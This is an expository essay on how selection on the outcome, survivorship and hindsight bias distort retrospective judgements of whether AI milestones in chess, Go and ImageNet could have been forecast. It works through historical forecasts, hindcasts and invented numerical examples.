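# Selection and hindsight bias in retrospective studies of AI milestone forecastability

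## What does it mean to say an AI milestone was forecastable?

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of performance, such as beating the human champion at the board game Go. Researchers, funders and governments want to know when machines will reach the next one. Nobody can check a forecast of something that has not happened yet, so many of them study milestones that machines have already reached. The most common cases are chess, Go and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which programs compete at naming what each picture shows. In all three, machines improved measurably over the years until they matched or passed human performance. The usual argument is that a line through the earlier results would have pointed to roughly the right year, so a line through today's results should date the next milestone. Other people look at the same cases, emphasize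 how sudden the Go victory seemed, and conclude that no such dating is possible.

The optimistic case for forecasting AI milestones relies heavily on chess. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda for the field, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) gave the regularity of chess performance as one reason to hope that AI forecasting could work. They cited the 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the extended line correctly put the defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They also called this forecast an exception. Most earlier attempts had done poorly, perhaps because the forecasters were predicting something as vague as "machine intelligence" and had no agreed measure to track. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked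 a panel of experts to rate research questions, how to validate forecasts of AI progress got the highest mean score for importance, 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it.

Forecastability here means how accurately a person could have dated an event, or given it a probability, from the information available beforehand. A retrospective study judges this after the outcomes are known. Forecasters still rely on trend lines and defend them by their record, and that defence rests on retrospective study. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the method's reasonably good record in neighbouring fields as one of its strengths. Its example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

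### The terms, on an invented benchmark

Suppose that an annual contest sets programs the same very hard test of 200 questions, one point each, and that the winners score 50 in 2001, 55 in 2002 and 60 in 2003. The winning score is the metric, the quantity that a forecaster plots over time. The organisers have announced that 80 points count as human level. That value is the threshold, and the crossing is the moment when a program first reaches it. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve, here a straight line, to past values of the metric and reading off when it will meet the threshold. The score rises by 5 points a year and has 20 still to go:

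(80 − 60) / 5 = 4 years

The forecast is therefore 2007, four years after the last result, but it is sensitive to the slope. At 4 points a year the crossing would fall in 2008, and at 2.5 points a year it would fall in 2011.

All this assumes that a point in 2003 means the same as a point in 2001. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint that audits the public record of AI progress, lists what a dated forecast needs besides a fitted line: a defined target, something to plot it against, a rule for the threshold, and scores that stay comparable. Scores can stop being comparable when a test is revised. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of a system, which is the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as the time a human professional needs. METR revised its measurement in early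 2026, and Costa compared seven systems that had scores on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the new scores rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new. With only seven systems, the estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390), but anyone who joined the two series could have mistaken the change in measurement for faster progress.

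To make a hindcast, an analyst picks a past date, applies a fixed rule only to data from before that date, and compares the result with what happened. In the invented contest, an analyst in 2015 sets aside every result after 2003, fits the straight line, and gets 2007 as the year a program would first score 80. A program first did so in 2009, so the error is two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies. They preferred hindcasts to fitting a line through the whole series because a hindcast puts the analyst in the position of a forecaster who cannot see the later data.

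That position also depends on the information set, meaning everything a forecaster could have known at a given date. For the contest in 2003, it includes the three scores, the winners' published methods, and any announcement that a rich company would enter the following year, but not the 2004 score. The boundary is harder to draw for real history. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2020) separates describing how a metric moved from working out what a forecaster could have predicted, using steamships as an example. When the aeroplane arrived, it was unclear whether Atlantic crossing times had been improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which means that ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time might well have read the trend as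 exponential and expected a much shorter wait. Korzekwa adds that records of building heights and bridge spans were scattered across the world, so probably no one person had all the data that a researcher has now.

### Three meanings of "forecastable"

Someone who calls a milestone forecastable may mean only that progress would continue. By that standard, a forecaster in 2003 only had to predict that the winning score would keep rising, which can be true even if the predicted date is badly wrong. If the winners after 2003 gain one point a year, the score rises every year but reaches 80 in 2023, sixteen years late. A milestone can also arrive much earlier than the previous rate of progress would suggest. AI Impacts calls a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate a discontinuity, and Korzekwa illustrates it with suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record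 span grew from 176 to 564 metres, about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge added more than 500 metres, over a century of growth at that rate, yet a forecast that spans would keep growing would have been correct throughout.

Knowing that progress will continue is also not enough to predict what kind of progress it will be. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the dominant systems between 2012 and 2019 learned from labelled examples and were good at prediction tasks. Some economists at the time pictured future AI as a better version of these systems.

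In a stricter sense, a milestone was forecastable if a forecaster could have predicted its date within a stated margin of error. A forecast of 2007 for a milestone reached in 2009 is correct if the margin is three years either way, but not if it is one. The analyst has to set the margin before comparing the dates, since a two-year error is small over a century but large in a four-year forecast.

A claim that a milestone was forecastable also needs to specify which period of data the trend is fitted to. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that pace holds, AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s, but if the faster pace of the most recent data persists, they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027. The two forecasts use the same metric and threshold and differ only in the data used to fit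 the trend. "Human level" is also an imprecise threshold unless the claim specifies which humans. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman play and Go programs took over 30, while image classifiers took three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet.

The third meaning is that a forecaster could have given a calibrated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen. Much published extrapolation does not include such probabilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put AI systems on a common capability scale and extend the trend of the best ones to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They warn that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend, so growth might slow, or speed up if AI begins to help with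 AI research. But they do not say how likely the forecast is to be wrong by a given amount. Farmer and Lafond regard point forecasts as dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. They ask for error bars at least, and preferably a full distribution.

Their model shows what that requires. Each year's value (they use the logarithm of cost) equals the previous year's value plus a constant drift and a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The same model can be applied to the contest scores, with normally distributed shocks whose standard deviation is *K* points a year. A forecast *t* years ahead can miss because of future shocks and because the forecaster has estimated the drift from only two yearly steps. Together these give the forecast error a variance of *K*²(*t* + *t*²/2). The chance that the winning score is 80 or more is then as follows.

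| Years after the last result | Central forecast | Chance if *K* = 2 | Chance if *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | under 1% | 16% |
| 4 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 100 | 94% | 74% |

Both columns are based on the same three results, and both have a central date of 2007 and show progress continuing. But a planner who wants to know the risk of the milestone arriving within two years would get "negligible" from one and "about one in six" from the other. Three results in a straight line provide almost no information about *K*, and further years of rising scores would fit either column if they were used only to show that progress continued. Evidence that the trend continued is therefore not evidence that anyone could have given a calibrated probability. Farmer and Lafond had a similar shortage of data, with series often only 15 or 20 points long, and dealt with it by pooling forecast errors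 across technologies. This let them estimate a roughly 5% probability that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

A crossing on the expected date does not show that the milestone was forecastable either. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of a crossing by 2007, another gave 30%, and the crossing happened. Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does well with 0.01 and the second does worse with 0.49. But if the real chance was 30%, the second forecaster was exactly right and the first was lucky, and only a run of forecasts could distinguish accuracy from luck.

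Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a series of forecasts with a confidence level for each, and later marked each one true or false. He gave 90% to the forecast that no human would defeat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and it came true. He gave 60% each to speech recognition being essentially solved and to progress on the video game StarCraft through deep learning, and marked both false. The average Brier score for these three is 0.24, about what a person would get by answering 50% to everything, but three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Brundage also conceded that a somewhat plausible reading of the StarCraft forecast would have made it true, improving the average to 0.18.

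With a longer list of milestones, one can compare the number reached with the number the forecasts implied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers with the same main title as the research agenda, simulated 10,000 sets of outcomes from the probabilities respondents had given of reaching each milestone by January 2022. It then compared the number of milestones reached in the simulations with the number reached in reality. A calibrated group should usually pass this test, but a badly calibrated one can pass too. For example, if a group gives five milestones a 10% chance and another five a 50% chance, the expected number reached is three, and the group passes even if all three come from the 10% set.

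Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that an event with a 2% chance each year takes fifty years on average to occur, and that before then a forecaster who says 2% can have a poorer record than one who says nearly zero. The chance of a decade without the event is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the worse forecaster will probably look better after ten years. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones.

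### What can distort the answer

A retrospective study of chess, Go and ImageNet has further problems, which come from how the cases were chosen and what the judge already knows. Selection on the outcome means choosing cases by the result one wants to explain or predict. These three were chosen because machines reached human level. Survivorship bias is the error that arises when failed or abandoned cases are missing from the sample. If the winning score in the invented contest had stayed at 65 until the organisers gave up, few people would remember the contest, and an analyst who had never heard of it would overestimate how well straight-line extrapolation predicts progress.

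Post hoc metric choice means picking the metric, scale, fitting window or threshold after seeing how events turned out. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to histories in which "you deliberately pick the time window and the metric" to suit a narrative. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it. Looking back at his AlphaGo forecast, Brundage called it "a freebie in retrospect" but added that it had perhaps not been obvious at the time. Finally, surprising victories become more famous than expected ones because people are more likely to remember and retell them.

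These distortions can push in different directions. Leaving out stalled trends makes extrapolation look better than it was, and hindsight makes the outcome look easier to foresee. A list of famous surprises makes AI look less forecastable than a fair sample would. Choosing a scale after the fact can have either effect, since the same history may look smooth on one scale and jump on another. Correcting only for hindsight will therefore reduce a reader's trust in trend lines, while correcting only for the selection of famous surprises will increase it. A list made up entirely of milestones that machines reached is also a poor test of calibrated probabilities, because a forecaster who gave every milestone a 100% chance of eventually being reached would have a perfect Brier score.

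## What could have been forecast about chess, Go and ImageNet at the time?

Forecasts made at the time are easy to confuse with trend curves assembled later when both appear on the same graph. Chess and Go have some of each, but almost all the evidence for ImageNet was reconstructed later.

### Chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had almost nothing to extrapolate from. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the first published program capable of playing a full game was Alan Turing's in 1951, which he had worked out on paper. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, so the forecast was 29 years too early. Crocker (1997) disputed even that date in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an online discussion list, arguing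 that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have been eliminated in the preliminary rounds of a real championship.

David Levy, a former Scottish champion, did much better. In 1968 he bet two AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) considered when a program would win a match for the world title, with nearly two decades of program ratings to draw on. Thirty years later, in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he wrote that the article had named 1997 as the first year in which this would happen. That forecast would have been exactly right eleven years ahead, but the evidence for it is his own later account. At least one reader of Levy and Monty Newborn's 1991 book took the projected year to be 1994, based on ratings from 1967 to 1985.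 A three-year error would still be small for a forecast made so far ahead. Russell and Norvig's extrapolation also gave 1997, but they published it only two years ahead.

The smooth chess curve that people often cite is a later reconstruction. AI Impacts took the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. That year the association moved some programs to much faster computers, and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when the new Rybka arrived, so both causes probably contributed.

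This series is weak evidence about whether anyone could have predicted when Kasparov would lose to a computer. Of its 35 year-end ratings, 22 come from after the match. The association also tests programs on standard hardware, whereas Deep Blue was IBM's own machine, so the ratings do not show when a computer overtook him. The ratings do show that progress was regular, which would have helped a forecaster in 1990 who had the first few years of the list.

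### Go before AlphaGo

Go has a richer record of forecasts, partly because Deep Blue's victory made people ask which game computers would win next. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. Finney read this as a consensus that it would not happen soon. It did happen before 2020, so a 60% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But a single probability for a 22-year period gives little information about the date.

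That same year Darren Cook asked Go programming enthusiasts when programs would reach strong amateur level and when they would beat the world champion. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts that John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, thought the answers too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000. Tromp won 4–0 in December 2010 but lost 3–1 to a stronger program called Zen in January 2012. His forecast was right by about a year, and it was one of the few in this history with both a stated threshold and money bet on it.

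Readers need to know how Go ranks work to follow the rest of the Go record. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, the weakest, down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals use a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can receive handicap stones, which go on the board before play begins, and one amateur rank is worth roughly one stone.

Between 1985 and 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran an annual contest that offered prizes to programs that beat trainee professionals at successively smaller handicaps. The trainees were about as strong as a European 6-dan amateur. computer-go.info, a site that lists matches between people and programs, records wins at 17 stones in 1991, at 15 and 13 in 1995, and at 11 in 1997. A forecaster who extended this trend of six stones in six years would have expected, in 1997, an even match in 2008. But no program won the next prize,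 at nine stones, before the contest ended, and in 2013 and 2014 programs were still winning some even games against 6-dan amateurs and losing others. The site's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains part of the delay. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped Go programs, which had no good way of using the extra power. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and can spread that work over many processors.

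### One dan a year

The best-known extrapolation is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. His estimate implied a date around 2024, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, about eight years earlier.

The error falls to seven years if the crossing is dated to 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers that year because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but a version that DeepMind revealed in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more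 than half.

Bostrom's forecast was conditional on the rate of improvement continuing, and there was evidence for that rate. On KGS, a popular Go server, Zen was ranked 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. It gained four ranks in three years, slightly faster than Bostrom's figure.

At one dan a year, a ten-year wait implies a gap of about ten dan. But Go has no single scale running from an amateur on a server to the world champion, so the size of the gap depends on how the forecaster joins the scales. computer-go.info counts a professional grade as only a third of a stone and treats a professional 9-dan as an amateur 9-dan. On that conversion, Zen, ranked amateur 5-dan in 2012, was four dan short. A forecaster who instead counted every professional grade as a full dan might have put the gap at eleven dan, with two from amateur 5-dan to amateur 7-dan and nine more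 to professional 9-dan. Commenters on the 2012 blog post also disputed Zen's starting rank. They argued that its KGS rank overstated its strength and that it was about a European 3-dan, which the post's author came to accept as reasonable.

| Zen's rank in 2012 | Champion's position | Gap | Crossing at one dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-dan | amateur 9-dan | 4 dan | 2016 |
| 3-dan | amateur 9-dan | 6 dan | 2018 |
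| 5-dan | nine full grades above amateur 7-dan | 11 dan | 2023 |

All three dates use the same program and the same rate of progress. Bostrom's decade is close to the longest of the three waits, though the published sentence does not name a starting rank. Computer-go.info presents its conversion as a simplifying assumption, and the page is dated February 2016, after the first AlphaGo result was public. Anyone who picks the four-dan gap today also already knows that it gives the right answer. These are reasons not to conclude that Bostrom made a conversion error and that the trend really pointed to 2016.

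Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, published a much closer date. In 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counts as one year off. Yamashita made the forecast when Go programs were improving quickly, and handicap games against top professionals suggest that a later forecast might have been worse. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 Zen beat a 9-dan with four stones. The handicap fell by five stones in 3.6 years, and a straight line through those two results reaches an even game in early 2015, about a year before AlphaGo beat Lee.

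Then the improvement stopped. Over the next three years, no program on computer-go.info's list beat an 8-dan or 9-dan professional with fewer than four stones. In March 2015 the 9-dan Cho Chikun gave Crazy Stone three stones and won, then gave DolBaram four and lost. Extending a line from the 2008 game through the DolBaram game puts an even match in mid-2020. So a forecaster who waited three years for more data would have been four years late instead of one year early. These hindcasts are rough, since they rely on single games and the programs ran on very different machines. Brundage also saw the slowdown in the KGS ranks, and conceded that it would probably have led Yamashita to change his predicted date.

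Expert opinion in the last years before Go programs reached world-champion level varied even more than the trend lines. Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade. Levy had been predicting that it would happen around 2035, which was 19 years too late. He reasoned that a Go player has 361 possible opening moves, against 20 in chess, and that strong players often cannot explain why a position is good, so programmers had little expertise to copy. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take at most five years. Brundage used such examples to argue that the "decade away" story came from cherry-picked opinions. His own examples have a similar weakness, because he gathered them after AlphaGo's first victory had become public.

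### How much did hardware explain?

AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, when it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Many people saw a sudden leap, much of which Brundage attributed to comparing programs that ran with very different resources.

Brundage (2015) had set out the general idea before the announcement, proposing in *Modeling Progress in AI* that researchers track several "states of the art" instead of one. The best result depends on the computing power, training data and human effort used. A forecaster who plots the best result on an ordinary computer followed by the best result on a huge cluster will see a jump even if the underlying methods improved steadily.

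The figures for AlphaGo fit this argument. Its largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. According to Brundage, the smallest version DeepMind tested, with one graphics processor and 48 ordinary ones, played only slightly better than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen. Hardware changes alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating (a scale also used for chess) from about 2200 to well over 3000, enough to go from amateur to professional play. The AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 members, while the team behind Facebook's rival program, darkforest, had one or two.

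Other Go programs were also improving. Programmers began using deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. The best version of darkforest gained two or three dan within months, and an experimental Zen briefly reached 7-dan on KGS in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend, and that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo would deviate at all from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

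There is evidence against giving hardware too much credit. Brundage himself pointed out that AlphaGo beat all earlier programs even with its tree search switched off, which suggests that its neural networks were a real advance. Also, nobody had plotted the adjusted trend. The hardware used in the Fan Hui match is uncertain too, since computer-go.info lists 48 graphics processors on one page and 176 on another.

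Hardware explains the jump in hindsight, but a forecaster would have had to predict how much hardware would be used. A forecaster in 2014 could have asked what would happen if a rich company spent heavily on Go. Brundage reports that game-AI specialists had discussed this about a year before he wrote and generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. But to predict a date, the forecaster would also have had to estimate how likely a company was to make that effort, and when. DeepMind did not announce the size of its project until after it had won.

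After DeepMind published its hardware tests, the method did support a real forecast, which Brundage made only a day before the match with Lee. He extended the relationship between hardware and rating from the two seconds per move in DeepMind's tests to roughly five minutes per move. This gave a rating of about 3500, close to Lee's. He also expected further improvements to the program and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, which it did.

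### What the online forecasters knew

Forecasting sites are useful because nobody can rewrite their probabilities later. On 22 December 2015, a Metaculus user opened a question on whether a program would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. The estimate was around 30% before the Fan Hui announcement and rose to about 90% after it. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) cites this shift as a measure of how unexpected AlphaGo was.

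The essay dates the 30% to before the match with Fan Hui, but the match had taken place in October, more than two months before the question opened. Forecasters were therefore estimating the chance of something a program could already do. They didn't know this, but some may have suspected it, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in public at a breakthrough in Go before the question opened. The 30% may therefore partly reflect guesses about what he meant, and nobody can tell how much lower it would have been without the hints. This makes it poor evidence that forecasters could have predicted the breakthrough from published results.

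The 30% forecast is also poor evidence that the Metaculus users were badly surprised, because the question covered only one year. If the chance had been 30% every year, the probability of no success after two years would have been 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so success within two years would have been about as likely as not. By the same arithmetic, an even chance of success within a decade implies a chance of only about 7% a year. The Metaculus users were thus much more optimistic than they would have been if they had followed Bostrom's extrapolation. However, their question set an easier threshold, because a win against any one professional would count, while Bostrom wrote about the world champion.

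The rise to 90% shows that people reacted sensibly to the news. According to *Metaculus Monday*, the estimate stayed below 100% because users disagreed over whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. The final record, Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), lists 131 forecasters and a closing estimate of 90%. Over the whole life of the question, however, the crowd scored −4.4, slightly worse than the zero a constant answer of 50% would have earned, because its estimate was below 50% for about half the period.

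The closing estimate on another site is even more flattering to forecasters. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters and shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question closed on 12 March, with the match under way. On the eve of the first game, the crowd's forecast was about 65%. Science News' *Year in review* (2016) quoted Stuart Russell, who had helped to extend the chess ratings in 1995, as saying after the match that "It happened much faster than people expected". His remark fits the 2014 forecasts better than those from February 2016.

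### ImageNet

The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010. Programs could make five guesses per photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and got an image wrong if none of the five was right. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and again in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong.

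Before AlexNet, then, a forecaster had two years of results. That is too few to show whether the error rate was falling by a fixed number of percentage points, by a fixed proportion, or in some other way. AI Impacts considers a fixed number of percentage points unlikely over the long run, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. It calculated that AlexNet's jump equalled three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). None of these counts as a discontinuity, but the figures are rough because there was only one earlier step to compare against.

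The ImageNet contest also began without a human threshold. The figure of about 5% comes from 2014, when Olga Russakovsky and her colleagues, who ran the contest, tested people on the same task. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) reports separate results for only two people. The first practised on 500 images, then got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong, and later histories use this score as the "human level". The second practised on 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong.

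The first person's error rate was measured on 1,500 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. That interval reflects only chance in the sample of images, not differences between people. Using the second person's error rate instead moves the date when programs overtook humans about two years earlier. The winning program of 2013 had an error rate of 11.7%, just below the second person's, and a team at Microsoft reported 4.94% in early 2015, just below the first person's.

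A hindcast shows that even a forecaster who knew the 5.1% threshold in advance could have learned little about 2015 from the early ImageNet results. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Extrapolating from that one-year change to 5.1% gives the following dates.

| Scale on which progress stays constant | Years needed after 2011 | Crossing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 9 | 2020 | 5 years too late |
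| Logarithm of the error rate | 18 | 2029 | 14 years too late |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 48 | 2059 | 44 years too late |

The scales that AI Impacts finds more plausible give worse forecasts. Once AlexNet's 2012 result is included, a straight line through the raw error rates from 2010 to 2012 reaches the human error rate of 5.1% in about 2014, only a year early. But in 2012 nobody had measured the human rate. By the time Russakovsky and her colleagues had done so, the best program was at 6.7%, and less than a year remained before a program's error rate fell below 5.1%.

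The table below lists the main forecasts and the information available to each forecaster. Errors are relative to Deep Blue's win in 1997 (chess), AlphaGo's win over Lee in 2016 (Go) and Microsoft's result in 2015 (ImageNet).

| Case | Metric available beforehand | Threshold fixed beforehand | Dated forecast on record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1958 | No rating series | Yes, world champion | Simon and Newell: by 1968 | 29 years too early |
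| Chess, 1986 | Program ratings | Yes, reigning champion | Levy: 1997 by his own later account, possibly 1994 | 0 to 3 years |
| Go, 2011 | Program ranks | Yes, superhuman play | Yamashita: 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Go, 2014 | Program ranks, no agreed conversion | Yes, world champion | Bostrom: about 2024 | 8 years too late |
| ImageNet, 2010–2012 | Error rate, two contests before AlexNet | No, measured in 2014 | None for the 5.1% threshold | Cannot be calculated |

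## How does studying only milestones that were reached distort the answer?

Forecasters had very different success with chess, Go and ImageNet, but programs reached the milestone in all three. Researchers can use such cases to measure how far each forecast missed, but not how often similar trends never lead to the milestone. Studying only these cases is selection on the outcome, which political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable.

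Geddes (1990) explained the problem with an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Suppose that countries A and B have grown quickly and countries C to G have not. An analyst who studies only A and B can find a trait they share, but not whether C to G lack it. If C to G have it too, it probably does not explain the growth.

Geddes's main real example came from research on developing countries, where scholars often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast while their governments kept tight control over labour, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes gave each developing country a repression score from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (for example, illegal unions or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. The pattern that had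 persuaded scholars did not appear in the wider sample, where repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth and the slope was slightly negative. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because a comparison of two variables can miss an effect that other factors hide.

An analyst can make the same mistake without looking at outcomes. Among the seven East Asian countries that Geddes plotted, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Specialists on the region had chosen their cases by geography, but East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing fast growers. A study limited to AI benchmarks with long, complete records could be biased in a similar way if organisers tend to stop publishing results once progress stops.

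In the AI cases, the metric rose for years before the crossing. Any metric that climbs gradually to a threshold must have risen beforehand, so finding a rise in every case is no evidence that a rise predicts a crossing. Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, made the same point to his students by noting that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). To test whether a rise is predictive, an analyst also needs metrics that rose in the same way but stopped before reaching the threshold.

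Geddes still thought studies of selected cases were useful for uncovering details, suggesting explanations, and explaining differences among the cases. It is therefore reasonable to ask why forecasters did better on chess than on Go, even though machines won at both.

Selection can also make a risky practice look good. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that managers learn from a biased sample because many failed organisations no longer exist and the business press concentrates on successful ones. Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a 5% return, while 50 of 100 risky firms earn 20% and the other 50 lose 10%. Both groups average 5%. If the loss-making firms close, an observer sees cautious firms earning 5% and risky firms earning 20%, and concludes that taking risks raises average returns.

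Erratic progress can look like fast progress for the same reason. In the invented test contest, a winning score of 80 after two years was far more likely with large yearly shocks than with small ones. If half of all contests had large shocks and half had small ones, almost all of those at 80 after two years would have large shocks. An analyst who studied only the contests at 80 might conclude that large shocks speed up progress, although the average rate was the same in both groups.

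### One hundred trends

The effect on forecasting is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a forecaster extrapolates 100 trends and predicts that each will cross its threshold in ten years. Forty cross within two years of the predicted date, 20 cross more than two years early, and 40 never cross. If a forecast counts as accurate when it is within two years, the forecaster's accuracy is

40 / 100 = 40%

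Now suppose that a historian later collects the milestones that machines reached. The 40 trends that never crossed are not on the list, so the historian finds 40 accurate forecasts out of 60:

40 / 60 = 67%

Both figures are correct. The 67% is the chance that a forecast was accurate given that the trend crossed. A person planning for a future milestone does not yet know whether the trend will cross, so the relevant figure is 40%. To calculate it, the historian would have to multiply 67% by the share of trends that crossed, which is 60%. A list of milestones reached does not reveal that share, because the list would be the same however many trends failed to cross.

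| Trends that crossed | Trends that never crossed | Accuracy among crossings | Accuracy over all trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 67% | 40% |
| 60 | 140 | 67% | 20% |

More detail about the 60 crossings would not help the historian decide which row is right. For forecasts that predict a crossing, 67% is an upper limit, because including the trends that never crossed could only add failures to the record.

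The effect is reversed for sceptical forecasts. Suppose a second forecaster had predicted that each of the 100 trends would never cross. She would have been right 40 times, as often as the first forecaster, but wrong about all 60 trends on the historian's list. A reader who knows only the list would think that extrapolation works fairly well and that scepticism always fails, although the two forecasters were equally accurate.

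The list also makes extrapolation look too pessimistic, when it was more often too optimistic. Across all 100 trends, the forecaster was too optimistic about the 40 that never crossed and too pessimistic about the 20 that crossed early. The list leaves out those 40, so the only errors left are forecasts that gave too late a date. The historian might well advise people to expect milestones sooner than the trend line suggests.

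A study of only the milestones that were reached is not enough for someone who uses the 67% to decide how far to trust the next trend line. One defence of such a study is that it is only meant to be about successes. When Denrell asked some experts on business "best practices" whether they had looked at failures too, they said they had not, because "we're interested in success". That would be a fair answer from a historian who wanted to know how closely people had dated the milestones that machines reached.

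### Crossings still to come

Even if machines eventually reach every milestone, a study misses those reached after its end date. Suppose that in 2014 a forecaster predicted dates for 90 milestones, 30 each for 2020, 2024 and 2028. In each group, machines reach ten milestones four years early, ten on time and ten four years late, so the forecaster is right on average. But an analyst who collects all milestones reached by the end of 2025 finds 30 that came early, 20 on time and only 10 late, which makes the forecasts look too conservative.

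| Forecast date | Crossings found by the end of 2025 | Average error of the forecasts found |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 (early, on time and late) | None |
| 2024 | 20 (early and on time) | 2 years too late |
| 2028 | 10 (early only) | 4 years too late |
| All | 60 | 1.3 years too late |

The missing 30 include 20 of the 30 late crossings, for which the forecasts were too early. Without them, the forecaster appears to have underestimated AI. Forecasts for later dates also had less time to turn out too early, and the analyst might mistake the resulting trend in the last column for faster progress after 2020.

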